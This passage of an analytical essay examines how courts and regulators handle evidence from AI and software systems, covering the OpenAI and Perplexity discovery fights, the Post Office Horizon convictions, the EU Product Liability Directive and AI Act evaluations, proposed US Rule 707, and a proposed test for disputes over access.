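OpenAI rejects the accusations, which a spokesperson called "blatantly false". In its August reply, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. It also described its conduct as routine, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

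By the publishers' count, they needed at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences to reach this point. A claimant with little money would probably have had to accept OpenAI's first answer, that it couldn't search the data. The publishers could afford to keep asking until a witness had to answer under oath, but the effort still took two years and they couldn't recover the deleted logs.

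### What the data costs

OpenAI also objected that a larger sample would cost more to retrieve and process. This is plausible, since each extra record takes some computing power, but Monaco's estimates are blacked out in the public version of the publishers' motion.

In *Britannica v. Perplexity*, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster accuse Perplexity, an AI search company, of copying their text into the database it uses to answer questions. Perplexity first gave them the data it had already produced for Dow Jones and the New York Post in an earlier suit, so they benefited from litigation that other challengers had paid for. They then asked for ten more months of data. Minerva26's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now* (2026) reports that the court ordered one more snapshot of the database and six more months of user logs.

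Perplexity had informally estimated that hosting the data would cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month, but it raised the figure to hundreds of thousands in sworn statements. The higher figure was not absurd, since one day of logs takes up about 20 terabytes and six months would take up about 3,600 terabytes. But Perplexity didn't explain the increase, and the court viewed it "with considerable skepticism". The court capped the publishers' payments at $6,000 a month, the amount they had offered. It could doubt the higher estimate because it had an earlier one to compare it with. In the OpenAI case, the publishers had no earlier estimate to compare with Monaco's estimate of the cost of building a search system.

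### Twenty-four copies

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats as evidence, and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show substantial copying. The court appears not to have ruled on these requests before 23 October 2026, when OpenAI relied on the sample in its main arguments about fair use. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI said the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates.

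Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats is 1.2 per million, so any one user would rarely see one. At that rate, 10 billion chats would contain 12,000 copies. The count includes only verbatim copies, not close paraphrases, and the publishers say the sample has too few chats in which ChatGPT searched the web.

The missing chats make the rate less certain. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the chats originally selected, partly because it had deleted some and partly because of processing errors. (The two numbers they give add up to nearer 9%.) If the missing chats were like the rest, replacing them would hardly matter. But suppose they contained copies ten times as often, perhaps because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats. The original sample would then have contained about

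0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 240 ≈ 46

copies, nearly twice as many as the expert found. Nobody can now check, because OpenAI says it cannot restore the deleted chats. A sample of 120 million would have given a more precise rate, but it would have had the same bias if the same kinds of chats were missing.

OpenAI says the publishers' side withdrew a key study in October after the company showed that plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

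In November, both sides were waiting for Stein to decide whether he could settle the fair use question without a trial. The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft have the burden of proof on market harm (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). If Stein agrees, gaps in the logs will count against the companies on that issue, even if he never decides who was to blame for them.

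## Legal rules that make the producer disclose or carry the burden

The publishers want OpenAI and Microsoft to carry the burden of proof on market harm, but English criminal law favours the party that relies on a computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Someone who disputes a program's output has to find that evidence, which the other side usually holds.

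### The computer presumption and the Post Office

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. This was often easy to show. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted the evidence of a store detective who knew how the tills worked but was no computer expert. Parliament later repealed section 69, which left courts to presume that computers were working properly. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for the repeal and began prosecutions based on its new accounting system, Horizon, the year it took effect.

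Thousands of Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. Courts convicted more than 700 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015, and the Post Office never had to prove that Horizon was reliable.

According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), a defendant can rebut the presumption just by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the burden then shifts to the side relying on the software. This was hard for sub-postmasters, who could see little beyond their own branch's figures, while Fujitsu had the records of faults across the network. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, cites the sub-postmasters' failure to rebut the presumption as a reason to change it.

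A very reliable program can also produce poor evidence of theft. Suppose 10,000 branches use it, and in one year theft causes a shortfall in 20 branches while software faults create a false shortfall in another 20. The program is right about 99.8% of branches, but nothing was stolen at half the branches where it shows a shortfall. A court can't see this without knowing how often faults create false shortfalls, and general assurances of reliability don't provide that number.

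Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log that recorded such faults. When 555 sub-postmasters brought a group action, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log, but the sub-postmasters' expert eventually examined it and many other fault reports. The case proved that Horizon errors had caused phantom losses, as Computer Weekly recounts. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss that the accused had to disprove. Later appeals and an Act of Parliament overturned hundreds of other convictions.

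This is unusually good evidence that disclosure can work, because the conclusion changed while the system and the people stayed the same. But disclosure wasn't the only difference, since the claimants also had commercial funding. Legal and funding costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement. A sub-postmaster facing prosecution alone could not have paid for that investigation, but producing the error log would have cost the Post Office and Fujitsu relatively little because it already existed.

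PROBabLE Futures wants software developers and the prosecution to bear the burden of proving reliability. The government's main objection, raised by the Ministry of Justice, is that having to prove every device worked correctly could slow prosecutions for rape and serious sexual offences, where digital evidence is common. The ministry therefore suggested treating messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates. That would avoid much of the delay while still requiring proof that a program like Horizon is reliable.

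The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. It appears not to have published a response by September 2026, when the presumption was still in place. Restoring section 69 would do little for defendants if courts again accepted assurances from people who know nothing about a program's faults. A duty to disclose fault records would more directly address the sub-postmasters' lack of access to them.

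### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes a duty to disclose and partly shifts the burden of proof. It covers software and AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Defendants can request evidence from claimants too. A court can also require a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which may mean organising it first. This helps claimants who can't afford experts to search through many technical files.

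Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link, but lets the court presume some of these in certain situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
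| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is the most important for AI, because technical complexity can count as an excessive difficulty. According to the directive's recitals, the claimant can show such a difficulty without explaining how the AI system works.

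The first presumption follows the economic argument that silence should count against the better-informed side, but it covers only the defect. Suppose a company faces a €1 million claim, and its records would raise the claimant's chance of winning from 20% to 90%. Without the directive, withholding the records reduces the company's expected loss from €900,000 to €200,000. If the court presumes the defect, the claimant must still prove causation and might win 60% of the time, so withholding reduces the expected loss only to €600,000. The gain from withholding therefore falls from €700,000 to €300,000. The gain disappears only if the court also presumes causation or if withholding brings other penalties.

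The presumption also depends on someone noticing that evidence is missing. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US copyright case that Cen and colleagues examine, Meta did not search a central database and a catalogue of its datasets during discovery. The plaintiffs learned of them only through a hyperlink in a document Meta had produced. A claimant in Europe could miss such a source just as easily. A court also can't order a defendant to produce records it no longer has because they were deleted.

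The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for other harms from AI, such as discrimination or copied articles. A European job applicant in Derek Mobley's position therefore could not use it to challenge a hiring tool. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have helped, because it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under some conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The European Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of its use. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

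The new directive's main cost to producers is probably keeping and organising records before anyone sues. Reed Smith advises companies to find out where they hold design, testing and software-update information and how quickly they could explain it. It also warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries. A company there may therefore find it harder to shield unfavourable test results from disclosure by having in-house lawyers direct the tests.

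Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules cover apps, software and AI from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

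Delay matters because a private claimant generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until it becomes part of national law. Until then, national courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. National versions may also differ. Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants but may conflict with the directive's requirement of uniform rules.

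Nobody yet knows how well the directive works. It covers only new products, so Wolf Theiss expects court decisions to take some time to clarify its practical effects (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

### Evaluations that don't need the producer's consent

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, legal authority to evaluate general-purpose AI models, whereas METR works inside Anthropic only by agreement. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess whether the provider is meeting its obligations when the information the provider has supplied is not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

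These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission also adopted a regulation on how to conduct evaluations, including how to choose the experts. It came into force on 10 August and covers the technical means of access and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that an earlier draft would have let the Commission demand access through interfaces, source code, model weights and the model's hosting infrastructure.

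Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which would be a strong reason to cooperate with even an inconvenient evaluation. An evaluation also takes up the producer's staff time and creates some risk that its secrets will leak.

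A legal power to demand access can still come too late. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market (Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act). The AI Office may therefore be unable to demand access to a company's most capable internal models, some of which METR examined by agreement. The EU Code of Practice sets a standard of at least 20 business days for testing before release, but the AI Office's own evaluation may begin only after the public has the model.

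Article 92 also gives private challengers no access, so someone suing over harm from a model can't use it to obtain the model's logs. Confidentiality rules may prevent the AI Office from sharing what it learns, and the Office needs enough experts and computing power to use its access. The powers are only four months old, and there appears to be no published evaluation of them.

### Evidence from AI in US courts

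The proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses a different inequality, between a party who presents an AI system's output in court and an opponent who can't question the system. Rule 702 requires a human expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. That rule also covers experts who rely on AI, but it's unclear whether it applies when a witness with no expertise presents the output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and doesn't know how it works.

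Under the committee's May 2026 draft, the party offering such evidence would have to establish its reliability and give its opponent fair notice. Establishing reliability would normally require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances other evidence, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show by other means that the error rate is low.

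The draft reverses the English presumption by requiring the party relying on the AI system to prove from the start that the system is reliable. But it probably would not have covered Horizon. The original version applied to "machine-generated" evidence. After complaints that this was too broad, the committee limited the rule to artificial intelligence, which it defines as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that adds up a branch's transactions doesn't fit that description well. The draft also wouldn't apply to TrueAllele results that an expert presents, because Rule 702 already covers them.

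A claimant suing the maker of an AI system would still need discovery to get the system's logs, because Rule 707 would not itself require disclosure. The rule could even hurt a challenger with little money, who might use AI to find patterns in a company's records and then have to pay an expert to defend the analysis. A company offering its own system's output might be able to use an employee as the expert, but it would also have to show that its method was reliable.

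In public comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts already had a problem, especially in criminal cases, while others thought it was too early for a rule. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called the proposal too broad. In May, the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study.

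Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Because no such rule is in force, there is no evidence on whether it would improve verdicts.

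### A test for disputes over access

American judges can already order disclosure, limit it to what is proportionate and punish the destruction of evidence. Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for using these powers in AI cases.

1. **Is more access necessary and relevant?** The judge compares what each side holds. The test ends if the claimant can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the producer has.
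2. **Is the request proportionate?** The judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim.
3. **Is there a safer alternative?** The producer can offer a different kind of access if it is equally useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

For the second step, let *B* be the benefit of access to the claimant and *R* the risk to the producer. The request passes if

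*B*(request)/*R*(request) ≥ *B*(baseline)/*R*(baseline).

Cen and colleagues define the benefit as roughly what the claimant would have to spend to recreate that access. The risk depends on both the size of a possible loss and its likelihood. The invented figures below show how the comparison might work for a hiring tool built on a large AI model.

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
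| Baseline: test queries with the employer's settings | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10 | – |
| A sample of past applications, without names | $600,000 | $40,000 | 15 | Passes |
| Source code | $500,000 | $200,000 | 2.5 | Fails |
| The full model weights | $100 million | $2 million | 50 | Passes |

The last row shows a problem with how Cen and colleagues measure benefit. They expect requests for weights to fail in such a case, but training a large model is so expensive that their measure can make the benefit enormous, even if the weights would add little to the claimant's case. Test queries, with a ratio of 10, would then be too poor a substitute under the third step. A judge could avoid this by asking how much the access would help prove the claim. Cen and colleagues rejected the chance of proving the claim as a measure because nobody can know it in advance, but a rough estimate of that chance may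 be better than a precise price for access the claimant doesn't need.

Taken literally, the first step could also reward a producer for deleting the decisive logs. The claimant might then be unable to prove the claim even with everything the producer still has, and the test would end. Judges would need to separately apply the existing penalties for destroying evidence. They would also have to rely on producers for many of the risk estimates, much as they do for the cost of searches.

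A producer that considers its secrets too valuable to disclose could instead accept an adverse inference from the missing evidence. This resembles the EU presumption, except that the producer would choose it over disclosure. Under the test, confidentiality counts as a risk and as a reason to offer alternatives, but it does not override the claimant's need for evidence.

The test is a proposal, so there are no results from its use. The closest precedent Cen and colleagues give is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination case in which old emails were expensive to restore from backup tapes. The court first had a sample restored to see how useful the emails were, then ordered more restored and made the claimant pay part of the cost. Such sampling can keep costs down without relying on the producer's estimate.

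### When one kind of access can replace another

Whether a substitute for the requested disclosure is adequate depends on what the claimant has to prove. Suppose a woman believes that a hiring tool rejected her because of her sex, and she asks for its source code and weights. The vendor instead offers to let her expert test a preserved copy of the tool with the employer's settings.

The expert submits 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one names a woman and the other a man. In 110 pairs the tool rejects only the woman, and in 10 it rejects only the man. A tool that ignored sex would split those 120 pairs about evenly, so the result is strong evidence that this one treats women worse. Testing a copy of the tool lets the vendor keep its code secret. It also serves the claimant well, provided the copy is the version that rejected her and she can make enough queries.

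Now suppose the tool never uses an applicant's sex but often rejects people who have taken career breaks. It rejects 60% of applicants with a break and 20% of those without one. Among the employer's applicants, 40% of the women and 10% of the men have had a break. The rejection rates are then

women: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%;

men: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%.

The expert's matched pairs would show no difference, because both applications in each pair have the same career history. The offer of test queries is therefore a poor substitute for the employer's records if the claim is that the tool disadvantages women as a group. More queries of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would the source code on its own, since it doesn't show how many women and men with career breaks applied. She needs either the tool's results for real applicants or a representative sample of their applications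 to run through it. Either way, each applicant's sex must be recorded.
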